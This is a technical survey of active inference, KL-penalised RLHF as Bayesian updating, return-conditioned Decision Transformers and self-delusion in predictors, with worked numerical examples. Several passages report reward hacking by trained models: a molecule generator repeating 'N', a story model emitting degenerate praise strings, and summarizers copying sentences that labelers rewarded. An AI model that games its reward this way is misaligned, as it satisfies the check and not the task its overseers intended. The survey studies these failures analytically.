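Hafner and colleagues allow a designer to include an ordinary task in the target by multiplying a model of the inputs by exp(reward). The result has the same form as Kappen and colleagues' reweighted passive distribution. If the designer keeps only the reward factor, the scheme becomes standard reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) restates the combined objective as a reward term plus a bound on information gain.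 Hafner and colleagues suggest that this second term may answer O'Donoghue and colleagues' concerns about exploration.

The paper also speculates that a rich enough world model could make task rewards optional, because an agent that matches the model's distribution would seek out whatever parts of its environment it can learn to understand. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this. It also concedes that the framework can describe any system that has settled into stable behavior, by taking the system's actual distribution as its target. By that standard, a stone at the bottom of a valley has a "preference" for being there. The fact that a system can be assigned a target distribution is therefore very weak evidence that it has preferences in any ordinary sense.

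### Four ways to specify a preference

A designer who replaces reward with a preferred distribution still has to choose the distribution. Torresan and colleagues tested four choices on a three-by-three grid with no obstacles. Each agent started in the top left corner and had four moves to reach the bottom right. It could see its position but had to learn what its actions did. Six of the 256 possible four-move sequences reach the goal. For each choice of distribution, they ran ten agents for 200 episodes.

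The preferences could be hard or soft, with or without goal shaping. A hard preference put nearly all its probability on one square, while a soft preference spread it out according to distance from the goal. Goal shaping marked out a route by giving the agent a different preferred distribution for each step, instead of the same one throughout.

| Preference | Performance | Learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
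| Hard, with shaping | Every agent succeeded from episode 8 onward | Settled on one route |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout | Settled on one route |
| Hard, without shaping | Slower still, with a sharp drop around episode 50 | Found all six routes |
| Soft, without shaping | Marginally better overall than hard without shaping, with a deeper drop around episode 50 | Found all six routes |

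The agents with a marked route did best at the task and learned less about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents without a marked route might cope better with a blocked path because they knew more alternative paths, but did not test this.

They traced some of the failures to the risk term. Suppose the preferred distribution gives the goal square a probability of 0.84 and each of the other eight squares 0.02. If an agent is certain that a plan will put it on a wrong square at some step, the risk for that step is log(1/0.02), or 3.9. If it gives all nine squares equal probability, the risk is only 1.3. A familiar four-step route that crosses three other squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of about 11.9. An unfamiliar four-step plan, with all nine squares equally likely at every step, has a total risk of 5.2, so it gets the better score even if it never reaches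 the goal.

A similar effect in the experiment led unshaped agents to rate some failing plans above successful ones. They still reached the goal in most episodes because they chose each move by summing the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, rather than following the top-rated plan. The effect also led them to try plans they knew little about, which helped them learn. It did not hinder the agents with hard, shaped preferences, because one familiar route matched their preferred squares at every step.

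The environment is tiny, so the exact percentages would probably not carry over to a larger one. The more general lesson is that specifying a preference is much like designing a reward. Torresan and colleagues compare soft preferences to rewards that give frequent feedback, hard preferences to rewards that arrive only at the goal, and goal shaping to reward shaping. They conclude that active inference and reinforcement learning have more in common than people often claim.

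Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, reach a similar view by showing that expected free energy satisfies an equation of the same form as the one for value in reinforcement learning, with the sign reversed. The reward for a single step is then the log preference for the next observation plus an exploration term. Because preferences are as hard to write by hand as rewards, their agents learned preferences from expert demonstrations. In their experiments, this performed comparably to established methods for inferring a reward from behavior.

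### Can a belief do the work of a desire?

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. Finding no milk in the fridge is a reason to stop believing there is some, but not to stop wanting some, and it may be a reason to go to the shop. Active inference appears to use one kind of state in both roles.

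*Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* suggests that higher-level predictions about the best way to reduce an error determine whether the system revises its model or acts. On this view, a prediction's direction of fit depends on how the rest of the system treats it. The mountain car simulation gives this idea some support, since lowering the precision of a single prediction stopped that prediction from driving action.

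The oldest objection is the dark-room problem. If an organism only wants to avoid surprise, it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. Friston and his coauthors report that their friends and colleagues invariably raised this objection when they first heard the theory. They reply that it describes going to bed quite well, but that nobody can stay there indefinitely, because a person in a dark room eventually becomes dehydrated or low on blood sugar, and those states are surprising.

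Hunger and thirst are surprising only relative to a prior that makes them improbable. A predictor that learned from its time in the dark room would find them less surprising each day. The reply to the dark-room problem therefore depends on a fixed prior that the organism will be fed and watered, and that prior contains what we would normally call its needs. Torresan and colleagues likewise say that minimizing free energy does not produce goal-directed behavior by itself, because someone has to specify the preferences. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that the problem is serious, and that the solutions available to predictive theories of the brain are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable.

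Friston and colleagues wrote in 2009 that rewards are just sensory states that an agent visits frequently. Chronic pain raises a related difficulty for this claim, because someone who has been in pain every day for years has good reason to expect pain tomorrow but does not want it. A defender can say that pain is improbable under a deeper prior, perhaps one that evolution supplied. But then the person has two distributions over tomorrow's sensations, one that gives pain a high probability and one that gives it a low probability, and the two play different roles.

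"Desire as Belief" (1988), by the philosopher David Lewis, predates active inference and gives a formal argument against merging belief and desire. Lewis considered the thesis that the strength of our desire for something equals the probability we give to its being good. In the decision theory he used, the desirability of an event is the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probability, so learning that the event will happen does not change how desirable it is. Under the thesis, learning this must also leave the probability that the event is good unchanged. The event and its goodness must therefore be statistically independent, and remain so whatever else we learn.

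Suppose a concert has a 50% chance of taking place, and there is an independent 50% chance that it would be good if it did. That gives four equally likely cases. A reliable friend then tells us that at least one of the two is true, which rules out the case where neither is. The probability that the concert would be good is now 2/3, but it falls to 1/2 if we also learn that the concert will take place. The thesis requires these two probabilities to be equal, so it held before the friend spoke but fails afterwards.

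Lewis's argument does not directly refute active inference, because a prior preference is not a belief that something is good, and an agent with a fixed prior does not update it on evidence. But this defense makes prior preferences look less like beliefs, because a state that no observation can revise, and that leads the agent to change the world instead, has the direction of fit of a desire.

*Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, a brain-imaging study, puts the word "beliefs" in quotation marks when it introduces an agent's prior preferences, such as a "belief" that it will be fed. In agents that plan with expected free energy, the risk term compares a predicted distribution, which observations revise, with a preferred distribution, which stays fixed. The predicted distribution works like a belief and the preferred one like a desire, though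 both are probability distributions. Torresan and colleagues describe the comparison as a contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent.

The single target distribution of Hafner and colleagues is a better candidate for a state that is both a belief and a preference, because it is used both to interpret past inputs and to guide the choice of future ones. To test whether such a distribution works as a preference in a particular system, we would have to give the system observations that contradict the distribution and see whether it revises the distribution or acts to make its observations match the distribution again.

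## The KL penalty read as Bayesian updating, 2017 to 2022

The KL penalty passed from control theory to generative models by way of music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, which appeared at a conference the following year, trained a small neural network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its own melodies wandered, and about 63% of their notes belonged to a stretch that repeated one note too often. The researchers took rules from a textbook on composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, and turned them into a reward. They knew that these rules captured only part of what makes a melody pleasant, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network as a "prior policy" and maximized

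average reward / c − D(new distribution over melodies, original distribution)

Multiplying this by c gives the objective that OpenAI later used for text, with c as β. The researchers credit the form to work on control by Todorov, Kappen and others.

After training with c at 0.5, excessive repetition fell to almost nothing, and the share of notes in a motif rose from 6% to around 70%. The researchers also trained a network on the rules alone. By the end of its training, the original network assigned its notes an average probability of 0.026, about the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options. In 192 comparisons, listeners preferred the penalized networks' melodies to the original's. The listening test didn't include the rules-only network, so the evidence that the penalty itself helped comes from those probabilities.

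In a second experiment, the network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. It could exploit the reward by writing "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers had to add special penalties for both. The share of valid molecules rose only from 30% to 36%, and a standard score for drug-likeness fell.

### Two halves of the penalty

The penalty on a text is β times log(π(x)/π0(x)), so subtracting it from the reward adds two terms:

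β log π0(x) − β log π(x)

The first term rewards texts to which the base model assigns high probability. The second rewards texts to which the model in training assigns low probability, and its average is β times the entropy of that model's output. Researchers have tried leaving out each term.

Jaques and colleagues used three training methods, one of which kept the first term and dropped the second. The best policy under that method is deterministic, meaning it always plays the same note after the same opening, so they had to add randomness back when they generated melodies.

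Ziegler and colleagues tried dropping the first term. They rewarded a model for writing story continuations that a classifier trained on Amazon reviews would label positive. With no penalty, the model continued different story openings with the same string of words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With an entropy bonus but no log π0 term, it wrote gibberish that varied a little more. In both cases, the average classifier score was equivalent to 99.97% positive.

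The following year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the same recipe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, training models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Training started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, and the penalty measured drift from that model. The researchers gave two of the same reasons for the penalty as Ziegler and colleagues, that it preserves variety and that it helps keep the reward model's scores reliable.

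These are reasons for restraining reinforcement learning, and the usual explanation has changed little since. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, says that without the penalty a model may exploit errors in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the formula for the best penalized policy in 2019, but they used it to check how well training was going. Korbak and colleagues built their account around it in 2022.

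### Distribution collapse

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" (Korbak et al., 2022) begins with plain reward maximization, under which the best model writes only the highest-scoring text, since any other text lowers the average reward. The paper calls this distribution collapse.

Collapse is a separate problem from poor exploration and a faulty reward, which are better known. Korbak and colleagues point out that solving both would not prevent it. A learner that explored perfectly would find the top-scoring text and then write nothing else. If the reward also captured human preferences perfectly, that text would be the best one, but they say we still would not want a language model to produce only that. As evidence that the problem occurs in practice, they cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which models trained on a reward became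 less fluent and more repetitive.

The theoretical argument is weaker when many texts tie for the highest reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for any text that contains the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many texts earn the full reward, so a model that wrote varied sentences about Paris would be optimal. In practice, a model trained on this reward ended up writing "Paris" as often as it could, though extra mentions earned nothing. The objective had the same value for varied and monotonous texts about Paris, so it neither required nor penalized this collapse.

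### The best penalized policy is a posterior

With the penalty included, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π0(x) )

where both sums run over all possible texts. We can find its maximum without any calculus, by the same rearrangement that Kappen and colleagues used for trajectories. The reward r(x) is the same number as β log exp(r(x)/β). Substituting this lets us merge the two sums:

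J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / [π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets looks like a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all texts, and define the target distribution by dividing by Z:

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The bracket is then Z × π*(x), and we can split the logarithm in two:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π*(x) ) + β log Z × Σ π(x)

The probabilities π(x) sum to one, and the remaining sum is a KL divergence, so

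J(π) = β log Z − β D(π, π*)

This holds exactly for every π. Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the model being trained, so raising J always lowers the KL divergence between π and π*, and J has a single maximum, at π = π*. The penalty uses a different KL divergence, which measures the distance from π to π0.

The target has the form of Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence. In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues derive the same result starting from Bayesian inference, using Levine's optimality variable. They set β to 1, require rewards of zero or less, and treat exp(r(x)) as the probability that text x is good. Z is then the probability that a text drawn from the base model is good. J equals log Z minus D(π, π*), so it can never exceed log Z. Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound, and raising it is the standard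 procedure in variational inference. On this account, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is approximate Bayesian inference.

### Three replies

Suppose a base model has three possible replies to a prompt: a bland one, a decent one and an excellent one.

| Reply | Prior | Reward | Prior × exp(r) | Target, β = 1 | Prior × exp(4r) | Target, β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
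| Bland | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Decent | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 13.6 | 0.084 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 149 | 0.912 |

At β = 1, the excellent reply becomes four times as probable as before but remains the least likely of the three. At β = 0.25, it takes most of the probability. We can check the identity by comparing three policies at β = 1, where log Z is 0.559.

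| Policy | Average reward | D(π, π0) | J | D(π, π*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the base model alone | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Match the target | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Always give the excellent reply | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.56 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to 0.56, apart from rounding. Always giving the excellent reply is much worse than doing nothing, because the penalty of 3.00 is larger than the reward.

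At β = 0.25 the same collapsed policy scores 1.25, and the best possible score is 1.27. So the target under a weak penalty still has some variety, but a policy without that variety scores almost as well. Adding a constant to all three rewards would leave every target unchanged, since it multiplies each weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z.

### Defining a target and reaching it

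Korbak and colleagues think the main practical benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates two jobs, either of which can fail without the other. Modelling means deciding what distribution over texts we want, and inference means getting a system to sample from it.

Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define a target. If a chatbot must never swear but should otherwise behave as before, a designer can use

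π*(x) = π0(x) b(x) / Z

where b(x) is 1 for texts without curses and 0 for texts with them. (The paper's definition has these two values the wrong way round, as the rest of its explanation makes clear.) Every acceptable text keeps its probability relative to every other acceptable text. A finite reward cannot do quite the same thing. If 10% of the base model's texts are acceptable, and they get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the target at β = 1 has only 23% acceptable texts. At β = 0.1 it has 99.96%, which still leaves some curses.

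Filtering is another inference method, which draws texts from the base model and discards some of them. In the three-reply example, we can keep each draw with probability exp((r − 2)/β), where r is its reward. At β = 1, this keeps 14% of the bland replies, 37% of the decent ones and all of the excellent ones, and the kept replies follow the target distribution exactly. We would need about four draws for each reply kept, or 18 at β = 0.25. Filtering requires no training, but the number of draws can become impractically large when texts are long and few of them earn a high reward.

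Fine-tuning does the extra computation once, in advance, but this is difficult because a network writes one token at a time. To match π*, it must adjust the probability of each next token by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the text. Levine's walker made the same calculation at each fork, but here there are far too many forks to do it exactly. Korbak and colleagues also note that a given network may be unable to represent π* at all.

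The 2019 experiments contain an example of each kind of failure. Two of the results show failures of inference. In the story task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward attainable at various KL divergences by drawing many continuations from a small base model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, their models' reward was well short of this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β and different random seeds also sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base model. Each β has only one π*, so at most one of two such runs can have reached it.

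Their summarizers show a failure of modelling. A model trained on 60,000 human judgments to summarize news articles copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that labelers were mainly checking for copying, because the check is quick and copied sentences are usually accurate. A better optimizer would not have helped, because updating on "labelers will choose this summary" gives a different posterior from updating on "this is a good summary".

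The Bayesian view leaves some things unexplained. Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also mention Anthropic researchers' finding that average reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The target distribution suggests a partial explanation. If rewards among the base model's texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the target's average reward is s²/β higher than the base model's, and its KL divergence from the base model is s²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly proportional to the square root of the divergence. But this relationship holds across targets with different values of β, and a model partway through training at one β need not be close to any of them.

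### Matching a target without reinforcement learning

If the Bayesian account is right, it should be possible to drop reinforcement learning and keep the target. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already developed a method of this sort, Generative Distributional Control (GDC). It minimizes

D(π*, π)

with the target as the first argument. The average now runs over texts from the target and not over the model's own, so the objective is no longer an expected reward that the model earns by writing. If the network can represent π*, both orders have the same optimum. If it can't, GDC penalizes the network most for leaving out texts that the target contains, while the usual objective penalizes it most for writing texts that the target makes improbable. Since nobody can sample directly from π*, GDC draws texts from a stand-in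 model and gives each a weight that corrects for the difference.

Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments with yes-or-no conditions. Depending on the experiment, a text had to contain a certain word or a word from a list on a topic such as politics or kitchens, or a classifier had to label it clickbait or "very positive". The target was the base model restricted to texts that met the condition. They reported that GDC struck a better balance between meeting the condition and staying close to the base model than the methods they compared it with.

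One of those methods applied ordinary reinforcement learning with π0(x) b(x), the unnormalized target probability, as the reward, so it had exactly the same information as GDC about which texts were acceptable and which were natural. The resulting model concentrated on a few sequences, and its samples resembled one another more than those of any other baseline. Maximizing a probability favors the most probable text, while matching a distribution also preserves less probable texts in proportion to their probability.

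From results like these, Korbak and colleagues argue for a "double dissociation", a term from neuropsychology for evidence that two abilities can each survive the loss of the other. Reinforcement learning leads to degenerate text when there is no divergence to minimize, while minimizing a divergence works well without reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the method's success, and that the method just happens to be equivalent to reinforcement learning with a particular reward. Korbak's thesis adds that this reward is unusual, because it contains the term −β log π(x) and so changes whenever the model does. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward for an action does not depend on how likely the agent was to take it.

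The claim that matching a target works well without reinforcement learning had too little support in 2022. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, observed that such methods were little used with human feedback, and attributed this to noise in the methods' estimates of how to adjust the network. They proposed a correction that gives negative weight to texts the model currently writes too often. On Reddit summaries, their model then beat the reference summaries 95% of the time, up from 61% without the correction, according to the reward model used in training. A separate language model acting as judge gave the corrected version a lower win rate, 65%, but still preferred it to the alternatives they tested. Matching a target without reinforcement learning can therefore work very well if the noise in the estimates is reduced, a problem that GDC had not fully solved.

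Minimizing a divergence preserves variety only if the target, π*, has variety, which depends on the prior and on β. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the top-scoring text, so a method that matched it perfectly would also collapse.

### When the update is literal conditioning

For the target π* to be the literal result of learning that a text is good, exp(r/β) must be proportional to the probability of "good" given the text. Only some rewards meet this condition.

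Korbak and colleagues' example meets this condition. If the reward r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the base model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. The curse filter also meets the condition, with a probability of 0 or 1 for each text.

The reward in Ziegler and colleagues' story task was the log odds that a text is positive, that is, the log of the probability that it is positive divided by the probability that it isn't. Maximizing this reward with a KL penalty differs from conditioning on the text being positive. Suppose the classifier rates one continuation 99% positive and another 99.97% positive. Conditioning would give them weights of 0.99 and 0.9997, while the penalized objective at β = 1 gives them weights of about 99 and 3,000. Conditioning on a fact gives nearly equal weight to all texts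 that almost certainly satisfy it, but an exponentiated log-odds reward keeps favoring the more extreme ones.

A reward model trained on comparisons is harder to classify. In the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r) is a reply's strength, and the probability that people choose reply A over reply B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Pandey and colleagues treat a reply's strength as its probability of being good. They prove that the posterior then equals the optimum of the penalized objective, provided β matches the scale on which the reward model was fitted. In the version of Bradley–Terry that developers usually use, this means β = 1.

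The proof is sound, but comparisons can't show whether its assumption is true. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, so that A's strength is 2.7 times B's. If strength is the probability of being good, and A is good with probability 0.9, then B is good with probability 0.33. But strength could equally be the odds of being good, which would fit the same choices. This would be the case if people judged each reply separately and we counted only the cases where exactly one passed. B would then be good with probability 0.77, and conditioning on "good" would favor A over B by a factor of only 1.2, rather than 2.7.

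Changing β raises another problem for the Bayesian reading. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.25 multiplies the prior by exp(r) four times, counting the same evidence each time. We could still call this conditioning if four people had independently approved each reply, but all four factors come from one reward model. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, after rescaling the rewards to have a variance of one. In the style experiments, a controller adjusted β during training until the KL divergence reached 6 or 10, depending on the task, without using any estimate of how strongly the labels should count as evidence.

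When a tuning parameter sets how much the evidence counts in an update, statisticians call the result a generalized or tempered posterior. They often use this method to discount evidence from a model they don't fully trust, which on the Bradley–Terry scale would mean a β above 1. A developer who picks a β well below 1 does the reverse, counting a noisy reward model's scores several times over. The update still has a Bayesian form, but in most practical cases calling it Bayesian overstates how well the evidence supports the result.

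The 2022 paper describes the evidence as the assumption that the fine-tuned model is optimal with respect to the reward. Taken literally, this implies a collapsed model, and Korbak's thesis changes the wording so that the model is optimal at trading off the prior against the reward. The mathematics is easier to interpret if the evidence is about a text. If someone has drawn a text from the base model and we learn that it is good, we revise our probabilities for which text it was. A fine-tuned model ends up with the same probabilities but uses them to write. The formula covers both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether fine-tuning has changed what a model expects or what it aims for.

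### Whether the penalty is only a training aid

Korbak also published the argument online, where other alignment researchers disputed it. One objection was that the best action is usually not random, so a model should choose whichever output looks best given the available information. If we want ten different answers, we should reward the model for answers that differ from its earlier attempts, since there is no reason to treat web text as the right standard of variety. On this view, the KL penalty aids optimization by keeping the model exploring and slowing its drift away from texts that the reward model can evaluate, and a developer with a better reward would want less of it. Another participant remarked that PPO already limits the size of each update, and that with careful tuning developers can remove the penalty from the reward.

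Some of the evidence from summarization supports the critics. In their final human evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues had every model pick the most probable token at each step, because this did better than random sampling. Readers therefore saw only one summary of each post from each model, and none of the variety that the penalty had protected. That variety may still have mattered during training.

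Even with a perfect reward, Korbak and colleagues would keep the KL penalty, while the critics would eventually drop it. But part of the dispute seems to come from what a reward can measure. A reward that scores each text separately cannot favor variety, because variety is a property of many texts together. To reward variety, as the critics recommend, a designer has to make the reward depend on the model's other outputs or on the model's own probabilities. The entropy half of the KL penalty already depends on those probabilities. The two sides still disagree about the other half, which pulls the model toward the base model.

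Korbak replied that this depends on what we want a language model to be. Staying close to the original distribution has only instrumental value if we want a decision-maker and see text prediction as a step towards building one, but staying close to the knowledge and patterns of inference in human writing may be valuable in itself if we want a conversational source of knowledge and common sense. Another researcher defended the penalty on safety grounds. If people can never give reliable feedback on something as hard to check as whether a model is telling the truth, staying close to existing text limits the damage from bad feedback. And if the aim is good predictions, the penalty lets us interpret feedback as selecting one of the conditional distributions the predictor already contains.

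## Conditioning a predictor on good outcomes, 2021 to 2023

If fine-tuning with a KL penalty is a way of conditioning a predictor on a good outcome, a developer could try conditioning on that outcome directly, without fine-tuning or maximizing a reward. The developer would train a network on records of behavior, each labeled with how well it turned out, then give the network a good label and have it predict the behavior that goes with that label.

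### Asking for a high score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, tried this on video games and simulated robots. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot try out actions itself. The usual methods estimate how much reward each action leads to, then pick the action with the highest estimate. Chen and colleagues instead trained a transformer, the kind of network used in GPT models, to predict the actions in the records.

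At each time step, the network reads the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the trajectory. If a recorded player scores 1, 0 and 2 points in a three-move game, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. Training penalizes the network only for mispredicting actions. Training it to predict states and returns as well did not improve its play.

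When the network plays, there is no finished record to add up, so the user supplies a target as the first return-to-go. After each move, a program subtracts the reward just earned from the target. An agent with a target of 3 that earns nothing on its first move still has a target of 3 on its second, even if reaching it has become unlikely. The target works somewhat like a fixed prior in active inference, since it keeps guiding action and disappointing results don't lower it. But the network outputs the actions that usually accompanied such numbers in the records, without ever comparing the target with what it is likely to achieve.

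In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to get a reward at a door two rooms later. An agent that moves at random succeeds 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 95% of the time when conditioned on success. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that estimates the value of actions, succeeded 13% of the time. The Decision Transformer had learned only to predict random movement, but the rare successes in its data showed which early moves led to the reward.

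On four Atari games, the researchers trained the Decision Transformer on half a million recorded transitions and scaled the scores so that a professional player gets 100. It scored higher than CQL at Breakout (268 to 211), slightly lower at Pong (106 to 112) and much lower at Qbert (15 to 104). Both scored far below the professional at Seaquest. On simulated walking and running, the Decision Transformer averaged 75 and CQL averaged 64.

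Chen and colleagues also tested whether the network was just imitating the best part of its data, by training another network to copy only the top tenth of the records, with no return in its input. When data was plentiful, as in the robot tasks, the two did about equally well (56 and 57 on average). With the scarcer Atari data, the copying network scored 29 at Breakout, about a ninth of the Decision Transformer's score. Conditioning lets a network learn from poor play without reproducing it, which helps most when there isn't much good play to copy.

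The returns the network achieved generally rose and fell with the target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target return. In practice, users generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026). Bayes' rule doesn't define the result of conditioning on something impossible, so a network given such a target is extrapolating from the pattern that higher numbers go with better play, rather than literally conditioning.

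*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls trajectory stitching the central limitation of these models. Suppose two recorded trips pass through the same junction, and one starts well and ends badly while the other starts badly and ends well. A method that estimates values can combine the two good halves. A predictor conditioned on a high total reward may not, because no trip in its training data has that total.

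### Good results that came from luck

Most of these test environments were deterministic or nearly so. When outcomes depend partly on chance, conditioning on a high return can favor a bad bet, as in the choice between Safe and Gamble. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested whether trained networks make this mistake in *You Can't Count on Luck*.

Their simplest task had three actions, and a random agent had chosen each of them a third of the time. The first action always gave 1. The second gave 1 half the time and a loss the other half, for an average of −2.5, and the third was another losing gamble. Of the records with a return of 1, two-thirds contain the first action and one-third contain the second. A network that learned these proportions perfectly would choose the second action a third of the time when conditioned on a return of 1, for an average return of (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) =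 −0.17. More data would only make a network match the proportions more closely.

Paster and colleagues also used two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. Half the training games came from a near-perfect player and half from one that always played in that column. In their version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear in random places, the agent won by building a tile worth 128. The best possible average return was 1 in all three tasks.

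| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These results use the most favorable target for each method. In the game 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with the full five million steps of data than with 5% of them. In Connect Four, a simpler return-conditioned network scored only 0.24, so the choice of network can also matter a great deal.

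The researchers' remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters, and trains the sorting so that knowing a trajectory's cluster does not help predict how the environment will respond. It then labels each trajectory with its cluster's average return and trains a network on those labels. In the gambling task, all the records of one gamble can fall into one cluster, so each is labeled −2.5 whether or not that bet won. Requesting a return of 1 then selects only the safe action.

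The method rests on a theorem that a network conditioned on a goal can achieve it reliably only if learning that the goal was met would tell us nothing extra about how the environment responds to each action. Yang and others found a counterexample to an earlier version, and Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem by requiring the policy to take the whole history into account. The remedy resembles Levine's, which holds the dynamics fixed.

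In a deterministic environment every trajectory can have its own cluster, and ESPER reduces to ordinary return-conditioning. Paster and colleagues confirmed that the two performed similarly on simulated walking and running. Their runs of the Decision Transformer with its original code came within three points of the published scores on four of nine datasets and fell short on the other five. The largest gap was on a running task, where the score was 43 instead of 87.

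Conditioning on a label avoids this error when a program computes the label from the text, because no luck is involved. But a label such as "the customer agreed to buy" also depends on the customer. Some conversations ended in a sale even though the salesperson was rude, because the customer would have bought anyway. A model conditioned on a sale would copy that rudeness more often than its effect on sales justifies.

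### Outputs mistaken for evidence

Luck affects what happens after an action, but a predictor that acts can also be wrong about facts that were settled beforehand. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind open *Shaking the foundations* (2021) with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer the menu is cheeseburgers. When the customer says it is tacos, the assistant agrees, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. They trace such errors to a model that treats its own outputs as evidence about the world.

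Their main example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens it. Over many rounds, we record which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert was told. A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

The model works perfectly for prediction. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there.

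Now we let the model choose. It has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random in the expert's proportions, say box 1. Its choice becomes part of the history, and by the same inference as before it predicts the prize with certainty, as it would have whichever box it had picked. But the correct probability is still 50%, since the expert's choice was evidence only because the expert's knowledge caused it, and the model chose at random.

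Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, a term from the study of causation for setting a variable from outside instead of observing what it would have been. The two rules differ by one factor:

- action as evidence: prior of the hidden fact × probability of the action given that fact × probability of the result given both
- action as intervention: prior of the hidden fact × probability of the result given the fact and the action

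In each case, we divide by the sum over all possible hidden facts. The second rule still lets the model learn from what it finds in the box. To apply it, we need to know what causes what, because if opening a box put the prize inside, the model would be right to expect the prize.

A second experiment extends this to repeated choices. A gambler faces five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows the best machine and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model trained to imitate the expert starts with a 20% probability that any given machine is the best. Suppose it picks machine 3. The two rules then give these probabilities that machine 3 is the best:

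| | Choice as evidence | Choice as intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After choosing it | 60% | 20% |
| If it then pays | 82% | 43% |
| If it does not pay | 33% | 8% |

Under the first rule, which counts choices as evidence, the model ends up more confident in machine 3 than it was at the start even if the machine pays nothing. Choosing the machine multiplies its odds against any other by six, and a loss divides them by only three, so every losing round doubles the odds. Ortega and colleagues ran each rule three times for 20 rounds. Two of the three runs under the first rule settled on a wrong machine. The second rule treats choices as interventions, and all three of its runs had moved to the best machine by the end. This rule amounts to Thompson sampling, the method that explored efficiently in O'Donoghue and colleagues' tests.

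A requested return can cause the same error. The user chooses the return, so it is not evidence about hidden facts, but a model that conditions on it will infer whatever facts would make it likely. If most large profits in a trading model's records came from rising markets, a request for a large profit might lead the model to infer that the market is about to rise and take on too much risk.

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions, but a language model receives both as tokens in one sequence, so it can treat its own words as evidence. For example, doctors often write notes after seeing a scan that the notes don't include. If a model with no scan writes that the patient has a fracture, it may continue as if a doctor who had seen one wrote that line. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text gives enough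 information about the hidden facts, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more. They warn that if the model's output goes into a later training set, that output will confirm the model's mistakes.

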